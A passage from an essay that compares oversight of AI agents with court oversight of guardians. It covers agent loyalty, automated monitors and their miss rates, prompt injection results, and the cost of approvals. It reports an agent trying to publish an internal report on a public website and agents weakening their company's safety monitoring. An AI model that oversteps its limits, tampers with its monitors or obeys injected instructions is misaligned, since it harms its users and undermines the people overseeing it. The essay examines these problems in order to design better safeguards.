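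That gap matters most for loyalty. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have thought a lot about getting an agent to do what its user wants, but much less about loyalty and the other people an agent deals with. If a shop paid an agent's maker for each sale, the agent might send the user there even when another shop was cheaper. Carol did much the same when she hired her husband's firm, and her payments to it would all look normal on a bank statement. A user could catch the agent doing this only by comparing prices, or if the maker had to disclose the shop's payments.

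Work on "fiduciary AI" tries to build loyalty into the design. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman set out a procedure in which the designer identifies whom the system serves, works out what is in their interest, and then designs and audits the system for loyalty and care. The first step is harder than it sounds. If Carol pays for the agent and instructs it about her father Walter's money, an agent that simply obeys its user will obey Carol, even though her duty under a power of attorney is to Walter.

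Shops and banks also need to know whose agent they are dealing with. A bank can read Walter's power of attorney to see what Carol may do. Steele reports that some online retailers and service providers ban AI agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending existing login standards so that an agent carries credentials linking it to a particular user and to the permissions that user gave it. These would help a shop refuse a purchase outside those permissions and help an investigator trace one afterwards. They wouldn't show whether the permissions were wise, just as a notary doesn't check whether Carol is honest.

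### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Software can check everything

Courts read only some guardians' accounts because auditors are expensive. An automated check can look at every action an agent takes before it happens, and in Anthropic's study its catch rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Choosing whom to audit, the main compromise in guardianship, is therefore much less of a constraint for an agent. Human attention is the scarce resource, and it should go to the cases that software can't settle.

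#### An agent isn't afraid of punishment

Audits deter Carol partly because she doesn't want to be caught. A fine or a jail sentence doesn't deter an AI agent, so penalties have to fall on the company that makes it or the person who uses it.

The warning signs also differ. Courts look for signs of greed, such as a guardian who writes cheques to cash or suddenly buys a new car. AI agents more often seem to go wrong by pushing too hard to finish a job. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. Nobody stood to gain from that, so a reviewer who looked only for greed would miss it.

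#### Many copies can share one fault

If a guardian steals from her father, one person loses money. If an update causes an AI agent to pay forged invoices for one user in 10,000, and 10 million people use it, 1,000 people lose money at about the same time. An insurer can spread risk across thousands of unrelated guardians, but it would face all the claims from the faulty update together.

The same feature makes random audits of AI agents more valuable. Catching Carol helps only her own father, but finding one instance of a shared fault can lead to a fix for every user. If a fault affects 1 percent of users, a random sample of 200 users has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one who is affected. If it affects one user in 10,000, the chance is only about 2 percent, so the company would also need complaints and targeted tests.

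#### The monitor may miss the same things

A second model can review the first, but it may miss similar problems, especially if the same company trained both. The automated check in Anthropic's study missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, attacked the check and found that it missed 12 percent of attacks, then 7 percent after improvements. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A monitor therefore needs its own tests, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the monitor's settings.

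An outsider can also turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in an email or web page, a technique called prompt injection. People fall for fraudulent letters too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent may work on many. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with the automated check running. About 6 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with that company's automated review running. These results are encouraging for the kind of attack the testers tried, but criminals will keep inventing others.

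### Does checking defeat the purpose?

One obvious objection to close oversight is that people hire help to save time, and an agent that asks about everything saves none. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes this case for coding, where reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. With auto mode's automated check, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. At some point, 62 percent of users had already either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are direct instructions to the computer.

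The objection holds for constant approvals, which take a lot of time and, as evidence from Claude Code suggests, catch little. It is much weaker against limits that don't interrupt anyone. Keeping a low balance in the agent's account doesn't delay a normal week's bills, and neither does letting it read email but not delete it.

Large or irreversible decisions are worth interrupting a person for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems, even with the automated check running. A user who answers ten questions a year about unusual bills keeps nearly all the convenience of having an agent. But Carol should expect to spend an afternoon on the decision to sell Walter's house, and someone other than Carol or the agent should read the contract before she signs it.
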